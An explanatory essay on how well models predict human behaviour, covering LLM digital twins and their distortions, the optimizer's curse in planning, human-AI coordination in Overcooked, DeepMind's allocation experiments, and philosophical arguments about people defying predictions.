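Psych-101 has little information about who the participants were. To build a digital twin, someone gives a general language model this kind of information about one person and asks it to answer as that person would.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) reports the largest public test. The researchers ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and circumstances. They made a twin of each person by putting all that person's earlier answers into the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and had the twin answer the same new questions. They had registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as whether people would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

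To measure accuracy, they divided the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's by the length of the answer scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 - 1/6, or 0.833. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. It is 0 if the twins' answers don't help predict who will answer higher than whom, and 1 if they reproduce the differences between people perfectly.

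| What the answers were based on | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, with no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The same prompt for everybody | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given hundreds of a person's answers were 0.002 more accurate than twins given only demographic facts, a difference that could be due to chance. The correlation improved to 0.197, but this is still weak, as the twins account for about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. Changing the language model raised the twins' correlation only to 0.232 at best, and twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1.

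Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people of similar age and background answer 2 and 4. Twins based on demographic facts might both answer 3, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the full twins rank the two people correctly. A correct ranking helps a planner decide whom to remind first, but not how many people need a reminder.

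### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and described five distortions. They did not predict these in advance, so the list can guide what to check but does not establish general laws.

The twins' answers varied less than people's answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average a twin was closer to the language model's default answer than to the person it was meant to imitate. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), which uses the same people's earlier answers, takes this result as evidence that adding more personal information is not enough, and that a model must also use the information in a way that preserves the differences between people.

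Where the twins departed from the default, they gave stereotyped answers. Their answers were closer to those of the demographic versions than to those of real people, even though the twins were given hundreds of other facts. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. A clinic that used twins to plan its appointments might therefore get its worst forecasts for poorer patients, who may be the ones it most wants to help.

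The twins' opinions were also biased towards trust in others, willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and acceptance of hiring by algorithm, compared with the opinions of the people they imitated.

Finally, the twins were too rational and too well informed. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly when people did not. In one new experiment, they did not show the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. They showed it strongly in a classic experiment, probably because the published result was in the language model's training text. A planner who checked the twins only against famous experiments would conclude that they share people's biases.

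### How 85% and 0.20 can both be right

These results seem to contradict an earlier, better-known one. In 2024, Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. Peng and colleagues explain that this figure is the twins' accuracy divided by people's own consistency when they answered the same questions twice. If people repeat 80% of their answers and their twins match 68%, the reported accuracy is 85%.

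People's inconsistency limits any model's accuracy, so it is reasonable to divide a twin's accuracy by people's own consistency. The resulting ratio measures how close the twin comes to that limit, but not how often it is right or how well a model would do with no personal information. In the first test of the twins that Peng and colleagues later used, accuracy was 72% and the ratio was 88%, which implies that people's own consistency was about 82%. If people were equally consistent in the 19 new studies, the prompt that was the same for everybody would have a ratio of about 90%.

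Park and colleagues also reported a much higher correlation than 0.20, but they calculated it across questions for each person. Most people agree more strongly that they love their families than that they enjoy paying tax, so a twin that answers like an average person will get a high correlation across questions even if it captures nothing specific to the person it models. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people for each question, which is what a planner needs to tell one person from another.

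Some of the difference could still be real. The interviews may contain information that a questionnaire misses. They may also have covered the same topics as the survey questions, which would make the answers easier to predict. The interview data are not public, so other researchers cannot check.

### Chiron

In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) tried to train away some of these distortions. Their model, Chiron, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model with downloadable weights. Its training included predicting some of a person's questionnaire answers or other attributes from the rest of their record, and scoring people on 109 psychological traits.

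Training Chiron on groups was harder, because published experiments usually report averages and spreads but not each participant's answers. Ye and colleagues so created virtual participants whose answers, taken together, matched the published figures. They trained Chiron on many different answers to the same description, which pushed it towards producing a realistic spread of answers instead of one typical answer.

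In tests on people outside the training data, covering 29 kinds of questionnaire and other personal record, Chiron predicted 50.4% of answers exactly. Three general models from 2026, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, predicted between 39.3% and 41.8%, so the weaknesses of general models in this area are not just a result of using old ones. Chiron led the best other model by 9.7 percentage points on the 25 kinds of record it had learned to predict, but by only 2.1 points on the other four, where it scored 39.1%. Three of those four questionnaires also appear in the data for the trait-scoring task, so they may not have been entirely new to Chiron.

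To test predictions about groups, the researchers used 15 experiments that they had left out of the fine-tuning. Chiron correctly predicted the direction of 38 of the 42 effects (90.5%), compared with 33 to 35 (78.6% to 83.3%) for the other models, a lead of only three to five effects.

Chiron had a much larger advantage in estimating the size of effects. Psychologists often measure an effect as the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups. If the averages differ by half a point and the spread is one point, the effect is 0.5. If a model gets the averages right but makes the answers too similar, with a spread of a quarter of a point, the effect becomes 2. The three general models had this problem, and their estimates were off by 1.25 to 3.90 on average, compared with 0.22 for Chiron. Chiron also correctly showed no detectable effect in 14 cases,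 compared with two to five for the others, but it detected only 20 real effects, while the others detected 29 to 31.

### Why groups are easier to predict than persons

Chiron gets about half of individual answers right and nine tenths of directions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since tossing a coin would get half the directions right. But there is a general reason to expect better predictions for groups than for individuals.

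As with the clinic's rota, individual errors mostly cancel out in an average if they are independent, but an error that everybody shares does not. The twins had large shared errors. Their average answer to a question was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average. Peng and colleagues estimate that a planner could do about as well by asking ten real people.

Comparing two groups can also remove the error they share. Suppose the invented clinic tests two invitations to its evening sessions on a human model, which predicts that 64% of patients will accept after the first and 70% after the second. The true figures are 54% and 60%. Both predictions are ten points too high, but they correctly show that the second invitation is better by six points. The clinic could still make an expensive mistake, because the sessions pay for themselves only if two thirds of patients accept, and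 the second invitation reaches that level in the prediction but not in reality.

The shared error does not always cancel either. If the twins ignore defaults, they will respond the same way whether or not the form has the evening slot already ticked, however many twins the clinic simulates.

### A trial with a bank's customers

Most of this evidence comes from surveys and experiments, where people's answers have little or no consequence for them. In a September 2026 working paper, researchers at the consultancy Oliver Wyman and at Columbia Business School tested twins in two field experiments on about 330,000 customers of a bank. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the experiments. The bank's existing models helped select which customers to contact about a credit card or transferring their salary payments. One group got the bank's usual messages. For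 the other group, twins built from account and spending data helped choose how to present the offer.

The new process led 25% more customers to move their salaries and 6% more to take up the credit card, though the credit card result was only marginally significant. These are relative increases, so if 2% of customers had moved their salaries before, 2.5% would do so now.

This design can show whether the whole new process worked better than the old one, if the two groups were otherwise alike. It measures what customers did, which a survey can't do. It can't show that the twins caused the improvement, because customers in the new process also received more varied messages, and variety alone might have helped. To separate the two effects, the bank would need a third group that received equally varied messages chosen without twins, either at random or by a simpler model. The trial also doesn't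 measure how well each twin matched its customer, since better messages for a few broad types of customer could have produced the same gain. Oliver Wyman funded the research and employs its first 12 authors, which is another reason for someone else to repeat the trial.

### A test before use

A new model should have to beat simpler models as well as the naive guess. For a digital twin, the simpler models should include the same language model given only demographic facts. The mega-study's 0.748 would have looked like a success without that comparison.

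To test how well a model predicts new people, the planner has to keep all of each test person's records out of the training data. If a patient's appointments are split between the training and test data, the model can score well by repeating that patient's habits, and the score will overstate how well it predicts patients who have just joined the clinic. The planner should also check the errors separately for richer and poorer patients, and compare the spread of the predictions with the spread of real behaviour.

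The new tasks should become gradually less like the old ones, as in the tests of Centaur, which used a new description, then a new set of options, then a new kind of problem. This shows how far the planner can move from the training data before the predictions become useless. For the clinic, the most important new task is responding to a suggestion, because its old records contain no suggestions.

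The clinic could test how well the model predicts new periods by training it on appointments up to June and testing it on those from July to December. A random split would let the model learn from appointments that came after the ones it has to predict. The main tests of Centaur and Chiron divide the data by person, task or study rather than by date, so they don't measure how quickly the predictions go out of date. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that Chiron treats a person's record as a fixed snapshot.

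Unlike other models of human behaviour, a language model may have memorised the studies used to test it. Leaving a study out of the fine-tuning data does not remove it from the text that the original model learned from, and the experiments in Chiron's test came from published research. One check is to run a famous experiment alongside a new version with a different story and different numbers. If the model shows the human bias only in the famous version, it has probably memorised the result. Testing the model on an unpublished experiment is safer still.

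The clinic can cover all four with one small trial. It writes a new invitation, saves the model's forecast, and next month sends the invitation to 200 patients whose records it did not use for training. If the model forecast that 70% would accept and only 54% do, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the margin of error is about seven percentage points.

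## Checking a plan made on simulated people against real ones

In its small trial, the clinic tested one invitation it had written in advance. But planners usually try many plans on simulated people and pick the one with the best result. A model that is accurate on average can still lead them to a bad plan, because they are more likely to pick plans whose results the model overestimates.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

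Suppose the clinic simulates 100 ways of arranging its evening sessions, each of which would really earn the same as its present routine. The model's estimates are right on average, but each contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of £10 per session. The largest of 100 such errors is about 2.5 standard deviations on average, so the clinic will adopt a plan that appears to earn about £25 more per session but actually earns nothing extra. Nine times out of ten, the best-looking plan will appear to earn over £20 more.

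Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. Their example, which *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options, all worth zero, and the highest estimate still averages 0.85 standard deviations above zero. At the clinic that would be £8.50. The best of 10,000 such plans would appear to be worth about £38.50, so comparing more plans makes the overestimate larger. Simulating the chosen plan again would repeat the model's error, so the clinic has to try the plan on real patients.

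Searching is still worthwhile if some plans really are better than others. Let the true values vary around zero with a standard deviation $\tau$ of £5, while the errors keep their standard deviation $\sigma$ of £10. The best-looking of 100 plans then appears to be worth about £28 and is really worth about £5.60. The clinic can correct for this by multiplying each estimate by

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}=\frac{25}{25+100}=0.2.$$

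If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the correction doesn't change which plan ranks first. But estimates are usually less accurate for unfamiliar plans. Suppose an unusual plan looks worth £25, with a typical error of £10, and a small change to the present routine looks worth £15, with a typical error of £5. The correction lowers the estimates to £5 for the unusual plan and £7.50 for the small change.

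A search can also lead the planner away from the data on which the model was accurate. In the robot experiments of *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a planner searched for movements that a learned scorer rated highly. Some of the scorers had learned from people's preferences. Searching harder made the true results worse on every task but one, whereas with a perfect scorer it maintained or improved the results on all but one. In one task, the planner lifted the robot's hand into a part of the workspace the data did not cover. The usual checks on held-out data did not reveal the problem, and the paper concludes that developers can check a scorer only where the planner will use it. These scorers modelled what people prefer rather than what they do, but a search exploits errors in either kind of model in the same way.

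*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes looking for such errors during training. One program builds the simulator, and a second, the adversary, searches for the policy whose simulated value differs most from its real value. For the clinic, this would mean using its real trials to test the plans whose outcomes the model is most likely to have predicted wrongly, instead of a random sample.

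### Cooking with unfamiliar partners

The best-known experiments on this problem use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it for 20 points, which count for both. At the time, programs had become very strong at competitive games such as Go by playing against copies of themselves. An opponent's mistake only helps such a program, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players, especially if the program was relying on the right move.

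Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, recorded pairs of people playing a cooking game in five kitchens and trained a program to imitate them. They then trained an agent with this imitation as its partner. Other agents learned by playing with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents. Sixty people each played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the imitation scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the other agents tended to act as if everyone would move in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

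Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner that searched for the best sequence of moves. It played well when it had an exact model of its partner. They had split their recordings in half and trained a separate imitation model on each half. When the planner used one of these models to predict a partner controlled by the other, it got stuck in loops. Both models came from the same kind of data, so even a modest error in a human model can ruin a plan that relies on it completely.

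The researchers considered another possible explanation for their main result, that the human model helped only because it led the agent into a wider variety of situations. They doubted this, but suggested training one agent on many kitchens to find out.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) gave that explanation more support. The researchers trained ten agents separately and then paired them up. In the hardest of the original kitchens, agents averaged 163 points with copies of themselves but 59 with each other. The researchers then started the agents' practice games from situations that arise when different agents play together. Each agent still practised only with itself, but the average with unfamiliar partners rose to 140. Most of the failures therefore came from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible habits, and the researchers concluded that the original game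 is a poor test of coordination. Their new version gives the players different information, and existing methods perform poorly in many of its kitchens. However, all the partners in these tests were programs.

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with copies of itself in a huge variety of computer-generated kitchens. They then had 80 people play with it and with other agents in two kitchens it had not trained in. It outscored an agent that had trained in those kitchens with a population of partners. It scored lower than the best method designed for a single kitchen, but people rated it a better partner, and it collided with them less often. The score alone would not have shown this, because an agent can earn many points by making the person work around it.

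Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the partners as well as the kitchens. The partners included copies saved early, midway and late in training, so they ranged from beginners to experts. The new agent also learned to predict what would happen next in the kitchen, which required it to anticipate its partner. With 73 new people, it scored higher than five other agents, including the one from Jha and colleagues, and they found it more adaptable and less frustrating. The comparison did not include the single-kitchen method that had scored best in the earlier study. The two studies show that varied practice can achieve a lot without recordings of people, but not that such recordings are useless, since neither study tested an agent trained on them.

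Adapting to the partner during the game seems to help too. In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), an agent that adjusted to its partner's skill and style scored 22% to 47% more with real people than an earlier method did.

Researchers still test mostly on simulated partners. According to *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), they rarely check directly whether an agent that ranks first with simulated partners also ranks first with people. The paper describes a planned study with 100 participants to test this. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), scores with the 40 human participants were generally lower than scores between programs, partly because the participants' experience of the game varied.

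Developers of AI assistants face the same problem when they use language models to play customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong, and often rated the assistant more favourably. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), changing only the language model that played the user changed an assistant's success rate by up to nine percentage points. A developer who picks the assistant that simulated customers like most might therefore end up with one that is poorly prepared for difficult people.

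### Sharing money among real groups

Google DeepMind's experiments are more encouraging. In Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, groups of four played an investment game for ten rounds. Players chose how much of their money to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%, and a rule determined how the fund was shared among them. The researchers trained neural networks to play and vote as earlier participants had, then trained an AI system to design a rule that these simulated players would vote for. New groups played under this rule and a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a final round.

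The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares, 60.8% against paying people in proportion to the amount they put in, and 54.5% against its closest rival, which paid people according to the fraction of their own money they put in. When one player started each round with five times as much money as the others, the AI's rule had no reliable lead over this rival.

To test whether the human data mattered, the researchers trained another system on simulated rational players, who maximised their own earnings. Its rule favoured the three poorer players so strongly that the richest one stopped contributing, which left all four worse off. The rule based on human-like players won 57.2% of the votes against this rule. When all four started with the same amount, the two rules were about equally popular, so rational players were a good enough model in that case.

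*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) later used a shared pool that could run out. The pool started with 200 units. In each round an allocator shared out units among four players, who decided how many to return and kept the rest. Returned units grew by 40%, but the pool could never hold more than 200. The researchers again trained an AI allocator on simulated players, this time to maximise the total the players kept over the whole game. They then ran games of up to 40 rounds with 160 new groups of people, 40 groups each for the AI allocator and three fixed rules. The equal rule gave each player a quarter of the pool, the proportional rule gave shares in proportion to what each player had returned in the previous round, and the mixed rule was halfway between them.

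| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players still receiving units | Inequality (Gini coefficient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| AI allocator | 65% | about 36% | just over 0.2 |

Players kept about 150% more in total under the AI allocator than under the proportional rule, the best of the others. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone ends up with the same amount, was low under the equal and mixed rules mainly because most players ended up with little. The AI allocator was only slightly better than the mixed rule at keeping all four players in the game to the end.

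When players returned too little, the AI allocator often gave them nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was fuller. The researchers copied this second behaviour in a simple formula. If the pool holds $R$ units, the formula divides a fraction $(R/200)^{22}$ of them equally and the rest in proportion to what people returned. The part divided equally is about a third of the pool at 190 units, but less than 1% at 150. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024, preprint) reports that the formula did about as well as the original AI allocator with new groups. After retraining on data from 453 more groups, the AI allocator earned players somewhat more than the formula, but with more inequality. Players still preferred the formula, which they found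 fairer and easier to understand.

Koster and colleagues say that the plan transferred to real people because the simulated players behaved almost exactly like them. The design of the study made this easier. The simulated players were trained on people's choices under many mixtures of equal and proportional sharing, so the data covered both generous and harsh treatment. The real groups played the same game, and each player made only one decision per round. The simulated players' behaviour even predicted how people would respond to the new formula, although their training data included no games that used it.

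A clinic would rarely have such favourable conditions. Even in this study, the 40-round games couldn't test the simulations' prediction that games under the AI allocator would last 271 rounds on average. A follow-up checked whether the benefit would fade as people gained experience. Groups played three games in a row, and their total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained AI allocator but fell under the proportional rule.

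### What old behaviour can rule out

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how much an idealised agent's behaviour in one environment can reveal about its choices in another. The agent has beliefs about causes and effects, correctly predicts the results of its decisions in the familiar environment, and always chooses the option it expects to work best. An observer knows what happened after each decision but can't see the agent's beliefs. The agent is "weakly predictable" in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and "strongly predictable" if the observer can rule out all but one.

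Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Of every 100 patients, 40 have good blood pressure. B works for all 40 of them, and A works for 20. If a second drug then gives everyone good blood pressure, the observer can't tell from the records how well the AI expects A and B to work for the other 60. The AI might expect B to work for anywhere from 40 to 100 patients in total, and A for anywhere from 20 to 80. It could therefore expect B to help as many as 80 more patients than A or as many as 40 fewer, so the observer can't rule out the AI choosing either treatment.

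In a simple case like this one, the observer can rule out A if and only if

$$P_B(\text{success}, z) > P_A(\text{success}, z) + 1 - P(z),$$

where $z$ means good blood pressure and the probabilities come from the familiar environment. The left side is the lowest success rate that the AI could expect from B after the change, and the right side is the highest it could expect from A. In the example these are 0.4 and 0.8. If more than two thirds of patients had already had good blood pressure, and the treatments had worked equally well among them, the observer could have ruled out A. Data from several environments can narrow the range further. But if the observer and the AI know only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision at all.

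Unlike the idealised agent, people make mistakes, hold false beliefs and have unrecorded goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* relaxes each assumption, and the predictions become weaker. If the AI's beliefs about the familiar environment may be slightly wrong, B could seem better by as many as 88 patients or worse by as many as 55. If the agent's true goal could be anything, we can infer nothing from its behaviour about its choices in the new environment.

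The theorem can therefore rule out certain choices for an ideal agent, but people may make those choices anyway. Its negative result is more relevant to people, because if the records aren't enough to determine what a perfectly consistent agent would do, they aren't enough to determine what a less consistent person would do either. A planner may have other evidence, though. The clinic can ask patients how they would respond to an evening invitation, or look at what happened when another clinic introduced one. It also needs only a good estimate of how many patients will accept.

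### Losing confidence when people surprise the planner

Tests before launch can't cover every situation, so the planner also has to detect when its human model is failing. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) develops a way to do this for a small drone flying near a person on foot. The drone predicts each of the person's steps with the softmax formula, which gives the highest probability to steps along the shortest route to the person's goal. Fisac and colleagues use the sensitivity $\beta$ to measure how reliable the drone's model is, not how rational the person is. A person who walks around spilt coffee is behaving sensibly, but the drone may predict their path wrongly if its model doesn't include the spill.

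After each step $u$ from position $x$, the drone updates the probability $b(\beta)$ that it gives to each possible value of $\beta$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta)=\frac{P(u\mid x,\beta)\,b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'}P(u\mid x,\beta')\,b(\beta')}$$

For example, suppose the drone considers only the values 10 and 0.05, and gives the higher one a probability of 90%. The person can step forward, left or right, and a sidestep makes the route 0.4 metres longer. If $\beta$ is 10, the chance of a step to the left is $e^{-4}/(1+2e^{-4})$, or 0.0177. If $\beta$ is 0.05, the chance is 0.331. When the person steps left, the probability of the higher value becomes

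$$\frac{0.9\times0.0177}{0.9\times0.0177+0.1\times0.331}\approx0.32.$$

Before this step, the drone predicted a 90% chance that the person would walk straight ahead. It now predicts a 54% chance of that for the next step, and a second step to the left lowers the chance to 35%. Because its predictions are less certain, the drone leaves the person more room. The real system uses about ten values of $\beta$ and gradually gives less weight to older steps, so its predictions can become more certain again when the person becomes predictable.

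Fisac and colleagues tested the method in simulated flights past 48 recorded walks by 16 people. When the drone's model was complete, updating its confidence in that model made little difference. When walkers avoided a spill that the drone didn't know about, the updating drone kept further away from them than drones with a fixed high or low confidence, and reached its destination sooner. When walkers headed for a goal it didn't know about, it kept a similar distance to the others but finished several seconds faster. The recorded walkers could not react to the drone, and the method assumes that people don't react. Later research extended this kind of planning to several robots and people, and *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) speeds up the calculation.

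The clinic could do something similar over days instead of seconds. If its model forecasts between 72 and 88 arrivals and only 65 patients come on several mornings in a row, the clinic should trust the model less. The clinic still won't know what patients will do next, so it needs a fallback that works tolerably well whatever they do. The drone can keep its distance, and the clinic can go back to its old booking routine while it collects new data.

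## Allowing for a person who tries to defy the prediction

People who know about a forecast can try to make it false, unlike the walkers who tested the drone's method, who could not react to it. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) describes an insurance agent who reads a driver's record and refuses to insure the car. The agent does not state a prediction, but the driver can tell that the agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully and prove the agent wrong.

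This driver mainly wants to avoid accidents. Other people care more about surprising the predictor than about which option they choose. Scriven thought this was common "in cards, business, love, and war", and argued that some of these people would be unpredictable even to someone who knew everything about them.

### Copying the prediction

Suppose a general can attack through either of two mountain passes, and the enemy wants to predict which. An attack that the enemy expects is worth 8 through the north pass and 5 through the south pass, and surprise adds 4. A surprise attack through the south is then worth 9, so the general prefers it to an expected attack through the north. In general, a person has this kind of motive when

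$$u > \max_i \bar u_i - \min_i \bar u_i,$$

where $\bar u_i$ is the value of option $i$ if the predictor expects it and $u$ is the extra value of surprise. The general must also be free to use either pass, know what information the enemy has, and have time to work out what follows from it. Scriven's argument then has four steps.

1. Suppose the enemy's information really does imply that the general will go north.
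2. The general draws the same conclusion from the same information, and so knows that the enemy expects an attack in the north.
3. The general prefers to surprise the enemy, and goes south.
4. The information therefore implied something false. Either it contained an error, or it never implied a prediction at all.

The general can work out the enemy's prediction without hearing it, so keeping it secret doesn't help the enemy. Reversing the prediction from "north" to "south" doesn't help either, because the general copies that step of the reasoning too and goes north. Lewis and Richardson (1966) point out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that the predictor may reverse the answer any number of times, but the person who wants to be unpredictable, whom they call the avoider, copies the last prediction and violates it.

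A third person who watches both sides may still be able to predict the general, as long as the general doesn't know what this person knows or doesn't mind being predicted by them. If there are only two passes, the general can't surprise two observers who each expect a different one. Someone with $n$ options can defy at most $n-1$ different predictions at once.

One objection is that if we knew everything about a person, he would have to do what we predicted. Scriven replied with an experiment on himself. Somebody announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he does the opposite. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have announced. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so he has almost certainly defied an all-knowing predictor's answer at least once. This convincingly shows that people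 can defy a prediction they have heard, but the argument also depends on their being able to work one out for themselves.

### Who finishes first

Lewis and Richardson found a hidden premise here. The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor was as good as any could be. Otherwise, it shows only that this predictor wasn't good enough for this avoider. So the predictor must have enough computing power to finish the prediction, and the avoider enough to finish copying it. But the predictor has to work out what the avoider will do, including the avoider's attempt to copy the prediction, so the more either of them calculates, the more calculation the other needs.

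Suppose the predictor and the avoider must each do more steps than the other to finish. If the predictor can do 1,000 steps and the avoider 900, the predictor finishes, the avoider runs out of time, and the prediction comes true. If the numbers are reversed, the predictor doesn't finish and has to guess. No pair of numbers lets both finish. Now suppose instead that each needs 100 steps plus half as many as the other does. Then both can finish with 200 steps each, and the avoider can defy a completed prediction. The argument for unpredictability relies on the unstated assumption that the real requirements are like those in the second case. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise.

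Lewis and Richardson illustrate this with two diagrams. The horizontal axis shows the avoider's amount of calculation, and the vertical axis shows the predictor's. In the first diagram the premise is true, and there is an area at the upper right where both have enough to finish. In the second the premise is false, and at every point at least one of them fails to finish. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that the first diagram is the right one. They compare the question to an arms race, in which there may or may not be a pair of armament levels that satisfies both countries.

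The premise is easy to miss because "both can do enough calculation" has two meanings. It can mean that some predictor could do enough against any given avoider, and some avoider could do enough against any given predictor. It can also mean that a particular predictor and avoider could both do enough against each other. The first can be true even if the second is never true. In the same way, every number has a larger one, but no number is larger than all the others.

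Lewis and Richardson therefore accept a weaker conclusion, that for any predictor there is some possible avoider whom it can't predict. They reject the stronger one, that some avoider could defeat every possible predictor. Imagining an avoider who can calculate for as long as necessary doesn't rescue the stronger conclusion, because a predictor could be unlimited too. If either finished, the other could also finish, and the premise would be true after all. If the premise is false, they both calculate for ever, and Lewis and Richardson don't accept that anyone could do that, even in principle.

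Their reply doesn't prove the premise false, but it leaves the argument without support. The weaker conclusion is still a warning for planners, because a simple model of human behaviour is easier to defy for the same reason that it's easier to explain and check. Few patients could reproduce the calculations of a large language model, but anyone can reproduce a rule such as "people who missed their last appointment will miss the next one".

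### A box with two lights

A person can defy a prediction without copying the predictor's calculation if the predictor reveals the answer. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes a red light when it receives the prediction "green" and a green light when it receives "red". A few lines of code would do this, so defiance requires neither free will nor intelligence. A predictor who keeps the prediction private may know exactly what the box will do, but one who has to enter it into the box first will always be wrong, however much time and computing power they have.

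*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) gives a human version. A machine predicts people with 99% accuracy as long as they don't see its predictions. Bob, a rebel, doesn't do something if he sees that the machine gives it a chance of 50% or more, and does it if he sees a lower figure. Forecasting a percentage instead of a definite action doesn't help, because no percentage stays correct once Bob has seen it. A rebel whose chance of acting fell gradually as the forecast rose would be easier to predict. Scriven thought that someone trying to defy predictions could also falsify forecasts about frequencies, for instance by doing something 30% of the time when the forecast is 70%. But if that person always subtracts the forecast from 100% to decide how often to act, a forecast of 50% comes true.

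The box becomes a puzzle if the world is deterministic, meaning that its complete state at one time and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. Someone who knew that state and those laws should be able to predict what the box will do, yet they can't give the box a correct prediction. Philosophers agree on what would happen but disagree about why.

According to Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers distinguish predictors inside the world from those outside it. A prediction made inside the world is an event that the box can react to. An observer outside the world could correctly foresee both the prediction and the box's reaction. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, agrees that the difference matters. But he thinks it doesn't explain why, if the past and the laws imply that the box will flash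 red, someone inside the world couldn't learn enough to work that out.

Ismael answers that determinism does not imply that such a predictor is possible. A list of past events, however long, doesn't fix what happens next, because something that isn't on the list could still interfere. The predictor would have to know that the list was complete, and nobody inside the world can know that. Predictors who reveal their answers also change what they are trying to predict. Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think the puzzle can be solved without such a theory, because it is contradictory to say that I correctly predict you will have eggs for breakfast and that, because you heard me, you won't.

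Victor Gijsbers relates the puzzle to the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that runs the first on its own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts, running for ever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will run for ever. According to Takács, who agrees with him, Gijsbers argues that even a predictor outside the world would give the wrong answer if the person could run its procedure and do the opposite. Rummens has replied that the halting problem has little to do with how people behave, and Ismael also rejects explanations based on the limits of computing.

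They are partly discussing different cases. The box does no difficult calculation and always finishes, so even a solution to the halting problem wouldn't help a predictor who had to reveal the answer. Gijsbers's explanation applies to an avoider who copies the predictor's method without being told the result. Every planner is part of the world, so it can face both cases.

### Matching pennies

A person who can't learn the prediction has a second defence, which is to choose at random. The standard example is matching pennies, which Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015) analyse in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*. Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin at the same moment. If the sides match, Alice wins Bob's penny, and otherwise Bob wins hers. If Bob shows heads with probability $p$ and Alice with probability $q$, independently, her average gain per round is

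$$(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

If Bob shows heads 60% of the time and Alice always shows heads, she gains 0.2 pennies per round on average. If Bob shows heads exactly half the time and follows no pattern, her average gain is zero whatever she does. If he alternates between heads and tails, he still shows each half the time, but Alice can win every round once she notices.

With two options, an avoider who tosses a coin surprises the predictor half the time, while one who copies the prediction surprises it every time. With ten equally likely options, choosing at random would surprise the predictor nine times in ten, so copying would add little. Randomising also works against a predictor with unlimited knowledge of the person, provided that the predictor can't foresee the random result.

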